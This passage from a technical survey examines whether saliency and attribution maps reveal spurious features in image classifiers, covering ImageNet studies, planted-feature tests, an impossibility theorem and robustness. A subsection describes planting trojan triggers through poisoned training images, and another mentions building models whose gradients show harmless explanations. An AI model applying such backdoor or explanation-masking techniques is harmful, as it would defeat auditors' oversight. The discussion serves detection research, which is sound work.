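x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

Here z is random noise, m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Singla and Feizi chose noise because a black patch would make the image less like the training data. If a network relies mainly on core features, noise on a spurious region should do little harm, much less than noise on a core region.

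The four standard networks tested lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. For some classes, a ResNet-50 depended more on the surroundings than on the object itself. Its accuracy on drakes (male ducks) was 95.4% without noise. With σ = 0.25, noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

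These results partly reflect the noise itself, which adds texture and can lower accuracy even if the network does not use the covered feature. The masks also differ in size, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the total amount of noise comparable. Like occlusion, adding noise could also fail to reveal a redundant spurious feature, such as the one in the watermark model.

### Sorting unaltered photographs

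Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and avoided altered images. Among 5,000 pairs of a class and a neuron, they found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. They then sorted each class's photographs by how strongly the spurious features appear:

spuriosity = average over the class's spurious neurons of (activation − class mean) / standard deviation

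When the images in a class are ranked by how strongly they show spurious features, otters in rippling water rank high and otters on land rank low. A model's spurious gap is its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. All 89 models tested had lower average accuracy when the spurious features were absent, by about 10 to 30 points.

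The classes with large gaps were mostly the same for different models. The gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and they varied 3.1 times as much across classes as across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data influence its biases far more than its training method does. However, nearly all the models were trained on the same data, so the study provides little direct evidence about the effect of changing the data. The gaps may also correlate because the lowest-ranked photographs are harder for any model. An otter on land might also be smaller or partly hidden, and sorting the photographs does not separate these effects as editing them would.

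In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious features were present. For "car wheel", it was 54.2 points lower on the highest-ranked images, many of which show most of a car. The car body is a spurious feature for "car wheel" but a core feature for classes of cars, so the models often predicted one of those classes instead. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of high-ranked images contained several labelled objects, compared with 8% of low-ranked ones. Some of the predictions counted as errors are therefore reasonable answers to an ambiguous label.

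The method also works for other datasets without new adversarial training. Wang and colleagues kept the robust network's neurons and trained only a new final layer. In a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, some important neurons responded to faces instead of hair. The images that activated these neurons most and least differed in skin colour, which a heatmap of the face would not have identified by itself. This suggests a racial bias, which one could test by comparing the model's accuracy on blond people with different skin colours.

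### When the spurious feature is enough

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, consider a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class when the object is absent. They object that the noise tests on Salient ImageNet leave it unclear whether a feature does this. Accuracy on otter images, for instance, cannot show whether the model would also detect an otter in a picture of water alone. In the watermark model, the relevant score is f(0,1), the score of an empty landscape with a watermark.

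Neuhaus and colleagues also used the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but combined its neurons. Principal component analysis finds the main patterns in which the neurons' contributions to a class vary between its training images. The class score then splits into

f(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

where each α is the contribution of one pattern. For the class "hummingbird", one of these patterns was a bird feeder. The feeder was visible in 15% of the training images, and part of it appeared in another 15%.

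They took the 128 patterns that varied most and generated an image for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase that pattern's α. If the image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network is still confident that it shows a hummingbird, the feeder is probably harmful. For each class, a researcher examined the ten patterns whose images gave the highest confidence, along with training photographs and Grad-CAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

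Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that showed only the spurious feature. Four ImageNet models labelled bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" would have been a correct answer. The feeder can therefore trigger the class in an ordinary picture. But Neuhaus and colleagues used the α values to help select the photographs, so the results may overstate how often a random picture of a feeder would cause the error.

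### Features missing from the input

Sometimes a prediction is wrong because the spurious feature is absent. If the model is f = w, a photograph of the animal without the watermark, (1,0), scores 0. Integrated Gradients with an empty picture as the baseline attributes 0 to both features, so it does not explain the error. With a watermarked photograph of the animal as the baseline, it attributes −1 to the missing watermark, but the user would already have to suspect the watermark to choose that baseline.

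Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the missing feature in the training images instead. They first measure how closely each training image is related to the prediction:

S = cosine of the angle between ∇L(training image) and ∇L(test image)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. If S is positive, a small training step that lowers the loss on the training image should also lower it on the test image. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap of the parts of that image that matter for this test image.

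To test the method, they trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the sheep photographs, but only in the training data. The network then often mistook unmarked sheep for cows. On one such test image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not explain the mistake. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

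They also checked the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, trained the network on this masked image for one more step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the 20% of pixels ranked highest in the heatmap, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear once they kept 70% of the pixels. The method needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

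### Models trained without labels

Many image models learn from unlabelled pictures and represent each picture as a list of numbers for later use. Kauffmann and colleagues study such models in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Because these models produce no class score, one has to apply attribution to another output, such as the similarity between two pictures.

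Suppose a model represents each picture by (c,w), where c is 1 if the picture shows an animal, w is 1 if it has a watermark, and each is 0 otherwise. The model measures the similarity of two pictures as c₁c₂ + w₁w₂. A watermarked picture of an animal, (1,1), and a watermarked picture of an empty landscape, (0,1), then have a similarity of 1, all of it from the watermark. Removing the watermark from either picture reduces the similarity to 0. An image search based on this model could return the landscape to someone looking for the animal, and a classifier built on the same representation could learn to use the watermark.

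### How many features the searches missed

The three ImageNet studies give different counts, partly because they define and test spurious features differently.

| | Singla and Feizi | Wang and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes searched | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Candidates per class | 5 neurons | 5 neurons | 10 patterns |
| Spurious features found | 160 | 630 | 322 |
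| Classes with at least one | 93 | 357 | 233 |
| Test of reliance | Noise on the feature | Accuracy with and without the feature | Photographs of the feature alone |

None of these counts is an estimate of the total. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their set may be incomplete. They found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth most important neurons than among the first three, so there are probably more among lower-ranked neurons. They also expected to miss features without a definite place in the image. Neuhaus and colleagues examined the same kind of network and found features that the earlier search had missed. In all three studies, people also had to recognise what the images had in common, which is easy for a bird feeder but may be impossible for a faint pattern left by a scanner.

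Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent searches, and the same method could estimate the total number of spurious features. If one search found 60 features and another found 50, with 30 in both, the estimate would be 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two searches together would have found 80 of these and missed about 20. For ImageNet, the estimate would probably be too low, because the searches all used the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and would all miss any feature that this layer does not represent. Researchers know exactly how many features a search has missed only when they have planted the features themselves.

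## Tests with planted spurious features, and a proved limit

Researchers who plant a spurious feature in the training data know what a good attribution should reveal. They might add a hospital's tag to every X-ray of one class and train a network on the altered images. They then compare the network's attribution maps with the position of the tag, or ask people who have seen the maps whether they would trust the network.

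Planting a feature does not guarantee that the network will use it, because different models, such as f = w, f = c and the watermark model, min(1, c+w), can fit the same training data equally well. Testers therefore need to check what the network relies on before they judge any attribution maps.

### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network then gave the matching label to 97% of backgrounds that contained no animal. It had learned to use the backgrounds, though this check cannot show whether it also used the animals.

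Adebayo and colleagues computed maps with 15 methods and compared them with two masks using the similarity index SSIM. The strict mask puts all the relevance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, compared with almost 0 for random noise. The relaxed mask weights the background by the attributions it receives when no animal is present, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on it. They conclude that the maps reveal the model's reliance on the background.

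The relaxed mask is an easy test because it comes from an attribution map. A method that only traced edges would highlight the same bamboo stems with or without the dog, so it could score well even if the network ignored bamboo. On the strict mask, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08, although they were the only methods that clearly beat random removal in the ROAR test. This is probably because both concentrate the attributions on a few pixels, whereas the strict mask covers the background evenly.

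For a user study, Adebayo and colleagues trained another network to identify ten breeds of dog, and produced a faulty version by replacing the training backgrounds with scenes such as snow or a waterfall. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells such models. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

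| Model | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they had expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. They rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Predictions do not reveal a model's reliance on a spurious feature when the test images also contain that feature.

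The study may understate how much people would use maps in other tasks, because many people can recognise a beagle without help and so can judge the predictions directly. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with images they know nothing about.

### Knowing what to look for

A person who already suspects that a model relies on the background can check whether the map highlights it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, in which the user does not know the spurious feature. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, X-rays of knees with and without arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. In each experiment, they gave the images of one class a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

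They measured reliance by adding the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

reliance = share of these images that the network now assigns to the class with the planted feature

They counted a network as reliant if this share exceeded 0.85, and as normal if the share was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The watermark model would count as reliant, since adding a watermark to an empty picture raises its score from 0 to 1.

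The next table gives SSIM values for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "correct map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, tagged images: reliant network and correct map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
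| Bone age, tagged images: normal network and correct map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, tagged images: reliant network and correct map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, tagged images: normal network and correct map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, untagged images: reliant and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Attribution maps for networks that relied on the tag matched it moderately to very well, but so did many maps for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, gradient saliency matched the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. Some of the similarity may come from the rest of the image, because the correct map is blank outside the tag and any map that is also blank there scores higher.

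The test on untagged images covers the case of a user who does not know about the tag and has no tagged X-ray to examine. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user, because the maps of reliant and normal networks look alike. Their results do not support this well. For gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and IG, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak or barely above weak on their own scale. Only guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for both networks. Even a visible difference might not help the user, since two normal networks trained from different starting weights may also produce different maps.

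The blurred background was the hardest feature to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a network used it, even when the tester knew about the blur. A heatmap can show which part of an image a network uses, but a person who sees a highlighted background still has to work out that the network is using the blur rather than an object in the background.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious features. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions. Two more groups saw other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, and influence functions list the training images that affected a prediction most. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

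| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network. SmoothGrad had some effect, since its users rated the reliant network one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions did not. A rating of 3 still means undecided, and a company could well release a model that its testers neither recommended nor rejected.

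Earlier user studies found similar limits. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) found that attribution maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

### Changed labels and planted words

Testers can be sure that a model relies on a planted feature if they change the labels as well as the images. For example, they can assign the labels "fox" and "wolf" to photographs at random, then add a watermark to every photograph labelled "fox". The animals carry no information about the label, so a model that labels new photographs prepared in the same way with much more than 50% accuracy must be using the watermark. The correct attribution is also clearer than for a watermark model trained on the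 true labels, where the animal could also produce the score.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues developed a procedure for controlling how much a model depends on particular features. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou's team tested several attribution methods with visible and invisible planted features and found the methods ineffective for the invisible ones. This agrees with the result for the blurred backgrounds.

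In text, the planted feature can be a word. If a tester adds a meaningless word only to positive film reviews, a model may learn to rely on that word, and a good attribution should rank it first. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran tests of this kind in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. According to Adebayo and colleagues, these tests showed that a method's success depends on the task, the type of shortcut and the dataset. A method that finds a single planted word may therefore fail on another kind of shortcut, such as a particular order of words.

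### Information that people may miss

People may miss a spurious feature because the attribution map contains no trace of it, or because they do not recognise the trace. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human user with a trained classifier. The classifier receives an attribution map and decides whether it came from a network that relies on a spurious feature. Its accuracy is the EDS, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

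Ideally, the score would measure information directly. For a perfect classifier that sees equal numbers of maps from each kind of network, the average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two kinds of maps have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were usually not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

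They trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks for each planted feature, using two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. The features were a small square, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The classifier learned from the IG maps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind. Its accuracy was:

| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the feature | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the feature |
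|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The most surprising results are in the columns for other classes, whose images contained no planted feature and did not belong to the class in which the networks had learned to expect it. Cardozo and colleagues write that a person would see nothing suspicious in the maps for these images. On 3dshapes, however, the classifier almost perfectly identified the networks that relied on the planted feature. They conclude that attributions contain much more information about spurious features than people can use.

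This conclusion needs qualifying, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults were known, and half of them relied on the exact feature it had to detect. An auditor usually has one network and no such examples. The reliant networks also learned from different images than the normal ones, so their maps may differ for reasons unrelated to the reliance. Cardozo and colleagues report no test with people in the main paper, so their claim that people would miss the signal rests on their own inspection of the maps.

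Their criticism of SSIM is more convincing. They made some artificial maps that highlighted exactly the right region and others that were pure noise. The EDS was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise, so it correctly showed that the noise was useless. The ideal maps had an SSIM of 1.000 with the correct map, but the noise still scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM of almost 0 between random images, which suggests that SSIM depends heavily on how the noise is scaled.

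### Trojan triggers

Security researchers plant features as triggers for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that make a network produce a wrong output when the trigger appears in the input. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans to test whether explanation methods can help people find faults. For each patch trigger, they altered about 1 in 3,000 ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the resulting dataset for two more rounds. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph then made the network classify the image as a bullfrog about 96% of the time.

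To test attribution, they added trigger patches to 100 photographs and computed maps with 16 methods from the Captum library. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. As in the randomisation tests, the control was an edge detector that ignores the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both ResNet-50 and VGG19. Gradient saliency, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other perturbation methods did slightly better than it on average, while methods such as IG, DeepLIFT and LRP did not.

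An earlier version of this analysis used the L1 distance, the average absolute difference between the map and the mask, and included a blank map as a second control. All but one of the 16 methods usually scored worse than the blank map. One caveat is that a map can alert a person without matching the trigger exactly. Still, the blank map should be easy to beat, since highlighting a single pixel of the trigger would be enough.

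The L1 distance can rate a map on which the trigger is obvious as worse than a blank map. A trigger of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224 by 224 photograph, so the blank map has an error of 0.082. A map that gives every trigger pixel the correct value of 1 but gives every other pixel 0.1 has an error of 0.092. Correlation avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every pixel does not change it.

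The test also suits occlusion unusually well because the trigger is a compact patch, much like the patches that occlusion covers. The trigger is also the only thing in the photograph that supports the wrong class, so removing it changes the prediction. The case corresponds to a watermark on an empty landscape, (0,1), where occlusion gives the watermark the full score, unlike at (1,1). Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small or very large features and with sets of features.

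They left the harder triggers out of the attribution test. Some of these changed the style of the whole image. Others were ordinary objects, which they consider perhaps the most realistic of the three types. For example, a fork made the network classify the image as a cicada.

They object more broadly that attribution methods can explain only features in images the user already has. They gave the methods an advantage by supplying photographs that contained the trigger, and an auditor might not have such photographs. The rest of their benchmark therefore tests methods that generate possible triggers from scratch.

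### The impossibility theorem

These experiments leave open whether a better method, or a better way to read the maps, could solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no way to read them can be reliable for a large group of methods unless the user knows more about the model. The group consists of methods with two properties:

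- **Complete:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline distribution. With a single baseline, this is the usual completeness formula.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and IG have both properties. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature, xⱼ, moves by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. Let g₀ and g₁ be two possible responses, for example a flat line and a rising one. The user sees only the attributions at x and applies some rule to choose between g₀ and g₁. The rule may involve chance. Its quality depends on two probabilities:

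- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of correctly choosing g₀, over all possible models that respond like g₀.
- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of correctly choosing g₁, over all possible models that respond like g₁.

The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to take every value in an interval that contains the tested range, and the baseline distribution must give some probability to values that are in this interval but outside the tested range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough. For both g₀ and g₁, it must include every model that follows that response whenever xⱼ is in the tested range, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous and made of two linear pieces outside the range. Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

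specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, since its specificity and sensitivity are both 0.5. Large enough ReLU networks meet the condition on the class of models if g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear. The theorem does not apply when the user knows that the model is linear, because a linear model's attributions determine how it responds.

The proof constructs models that respond differently in the tested range but have the same attributions. A model that depends only on the watermark is enough to show how. Let the input be w = 1, the baseline w = 0 and the tested range 0.5 to 1.5. Every complete and linear method must then give the watermark f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

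| Model | Attribution of w | Output as w goes from 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2w) | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| w | 1 | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| min(3w, 2−w) | 1 | Falls from 1.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Stays at 1 |

A feature with an attribution of 1 can have a flat, rising or falling response, and a flat response can occur with an attribution of 0 or 1. Suppose a user's rule is to answer "rising" with probability p when the attribution is 1. The user is then right about the model w with probability p and about the model min(1, 2w) with probability 1 − p, so the rule's specificity and sensitivity cannot add up to more than 1.

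Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to spurious features. The user has to distinguish models whose output does not change when the feature increases by up to δ from models whose output changes by at least ε. Their formula for this test uses the size of the output instead of its change, which is equivalent if the output at x is 0. The theorem covers both versions, as well as the question of whether someone should raise or lower a feature, such as income in a loan application, to get a better result.

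Gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. In the table, the gradients at w = 1 are 0, 1, −1 and 0, which correctly describe all four responses. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to answer the question reliably if the change is small enough. The size limit depends on the model, since a response may be flat at the input and steep just beyond it.

### From the worst case to trained networks

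The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires a rule to work for every possible model, including models that ordinary training might never produce. It does not prove that attributions are useless for a typical network. It is also fair to object that IG measures the rise from the baseline and was never meant to describe small changes near the input, but this means that a zero attribution does not show that a feature has no effect.

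Bilodeau and colleagues give two arguments that the problem is not rare. They prove that, for some simple families of curves and suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. One example is the family of curves ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The slope is positive if a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if a is above about 2.8, so the signs disagree for about 31% of the curves.

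They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed the value of each feature they examined by up to 10% of its range and recorded how much the output varied. A feature counted as influential if the output varied more than it did in 80% of a comparison sample. They then checked whether large attributions identified the influential features. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

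The image results are weak evidence about watermarks, because each feature in that experiment was a single pixel. A watermark covers many pixels, and changing one of them may hardly affect the score even if the network depends on the whole mark. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

### Two models with the same attributions

The watermark model shows the same limit when the animal is also in the picture. Compare it with (c+w)/2, the average of the two features. With an empty picture as the baseline, IG gives the watermark and the animal 1/2 each in both models, and so do Shapley values. The models respond differently to changes in the watermark:

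| | min(1, c+w) | (c+w)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions at (1,1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Score with a fainter watermark, f(1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Score without the watermark, f(1,0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score with the watermark alone, f(0,1) | 1 | 0.5 |

Deleting the watermark halves the average model's score and leaves the watermark model's score unchanged. Someone who saw only the attributions could not tell which result to expect. The theorem covers making the watermark fainter but not deleting it completely, because deletion moves the watermark to its baseline value, which must lie outside the tested range. The example therefore shows that the ambiguity can also occur where the theorem does not apply.

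### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model on inputs chosen to find out, as in the last three rows of the table. Testing a photograph with the watermark removed, or an empty landscape with it added, takes a single run.

Checking a whole range of values takes more runs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 when the watermark's strength increases by up to 0.05, and knows that the output never changes faster than the strength does. If such a change exists, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, because the strength has to change by at least 0.01 for the output to change by 0.01. A run at a random point in the range then misses the change with probability at most 0.8, and 11 independent runs all miss it with probability at most 0.8¹¹,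 or about 9%. If the output is constant across the range, the test never raises a false alarm.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits of 0.01 and 0.05, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change more than 90% of the time. Real watermarks have far more pixels, so this exhaustive approach is practical only if the tester treats the whole mark as one feature.

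That requires the tester to already suspect the watermark, which the participants without a warning could not do. Testers can still use attribution maps to look for candidates to test.

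## What saliency maps show about adversarial robustness

Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks tend to have clearer saliency maps than ordinary networks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, drew attention to this difference when they compared the two kinds of network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Adversarial training looks for the small change δ to each training image that raises the loss L most, and then trains the network on the changed image:

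minimise the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. Singla and Feizi later used an adversarially trained network to search for spurious features.

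Tsipras and colleagues judged the gradients by eye and called their experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) found that claims about human-like vision in robust networks were still based mostly on visualisations.

The observation that robust networks have clear saliency maps does not show that a network with clear maps is robust. A reliable way to infer robustness from a clear map would be useful to testers, because a saliency map takes one backward pass and a serious attack takes many.

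### Strong and weak features

Tsipras and colleagues also describe a simple dataset in which robust and ordinary classifiers use different features. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only 0.03 from zero in the direction of the label.

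A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary can move this average to the wrong side of the decision threshold by shifting every weak feature by 0.06, which reduces its accuracy to about 0.1%. The same shift cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate under attack.

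The example was meant to explain why robust training can lower ordinary accuracy, but it also suggests why the maps look different. The first classifier's gradient is spread over 10,000 features, while the second's is concentrated on one.

A strong feature need not be a core feature. A bold watermark that appears on 95% of the animal photographs would also survive small changes to the pixels, so adversarial training would not push the model to ignore it. The model's saliency map might then show the watermark very clearly.

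### The distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a mathematical reason for the clearer maps. They measure robustness at an input x by the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. This distance is easy to calculate for a linear classifier that multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results. The sum is written ⟨x,z⟩, where z contains the weights, and the classifier predicts one class when it is positive and the other when it is negative.

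To change the label, a perturbation e has to cancel the score, so ⟨e,z⟩ must reach −⟨x,z⟩. The shortest such perturbation points straight along z, and its length is

ρ(x) = |⟨x,z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. The gradient of a linear score is z itself, so the same expression also measures how closely the saliency map resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues call it the alignment.

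For a two-pixel image x = (3,4), a linear classifier with weights (3,4) has its decision boundary at distance 25/5 = 5, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary erases the whole image. With weights (1,0), the distance is 3, because setting the first pixel to zero is enough. The first classifier's saliency map looks exactly like the image, while the second's shows only the first pixel.

Adding a constant to the score breaks this equality. With weights (1,0) and a bias of 2, the distance rises to 5, but the alignment is still 3.

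Neural networks have many biases. Etmann and colleagues show that every class score of a ReLU network splits into two parts:

f(x) = ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ + bias part

The first part is the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions.

For a network with several classes, let g be the gradient of the predicted class's score and g′ the gradient of the difference between that score and the score of the nearest rival class. Write u and u′ for the same gradients scaled to length 1, β for the bias part of the difference, and α(x) for the alignment of x with g. Then

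ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖u′ − u‖ + |β| / ‖g′‖

where ρ(x) is now an estimate of the distance that treats the network as linear around x. The second term is large when the pixels that support the class differ from those that separate it from its rival. A watermark that raises the scores for "fox" and "wolf" equally, for instance, appears in g but not in g′. The last term is the effect of the biases.

When both error terms are small, an input can be far from the decision boundary only if its saliency map is well aligned. But the bound sets no minimum distance, so an input with a well-aligned map can still be close to the boundary.

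### Alignment in trained networks

To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven regularisation strengths. They made the networks robust to different degrees by penalising large gradients of the loss instead of using adversarial training. They then created 1,000 adversarial examples per model with each of three attack methods.

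On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. The results were broadly similar for all three attacks, and the linear estimate of the distance agreed well with the distances the best attack found.

The relation was much weaker for individual images. Within one MNIST model, images farther from the boundary clearly had better-aligned maps, but within an ImageNet model there was no visible correlation. The alignment measure ignores the sign of ⟨x,g⟩, and on ImageNet the signed values were centred near zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as with it. The rise in median alignment therefore reflects larger values in both directions.

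The error terms help explain the difference between the datasets. As the ImageNet models became more robust, the linear part grew from about 40% to almost 100% of the score difference between the predicted class and its rival. The stronger penalty apparently made these networks behave more like the linear example. On MNIST, the linear part dominated at first, but its share suddenly fell below half at about the point where alignment levelled off.

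Etmann and colleagues also warn against treating alignment as a measure of how readable a map is. Alignment changes when the same pixels are encoded differently, and it does not increase when a map correctly marks the absence of something in a black region.

### From a clear map to a robust model

The watermark model, min(1, c+w), shows how far clarity and robustness can come apart. Assume that it predicts the animal whenever the score exceeds 1/2, and compare a faint photograph with a normal one:

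| Input | Saliency map | Distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | (1, 1), perfectly aligned with the image | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0), blank | 1.06 |

The faint photograph has the best possible saliency map but is easy to attack. For the normal photograph, saturation makes the prediction much harder to change, but it also removes the gradient, so no map is visible.

Conversely, there is some evidence that training a network towards human-like gradients can make it more robust, a finding that Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). This finding applies when training rewards such gradients, and a tester given a finished model usually doesn't know why its maps look clear. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) points out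 that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so someone could build a model that shows harmless explanations.

### Whether gradients mark the features that matter

A map can look clear without highlighting the pixels that determine the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a variant of ROAR, the test that removes pixels and retrains the network. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients and trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

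DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k%

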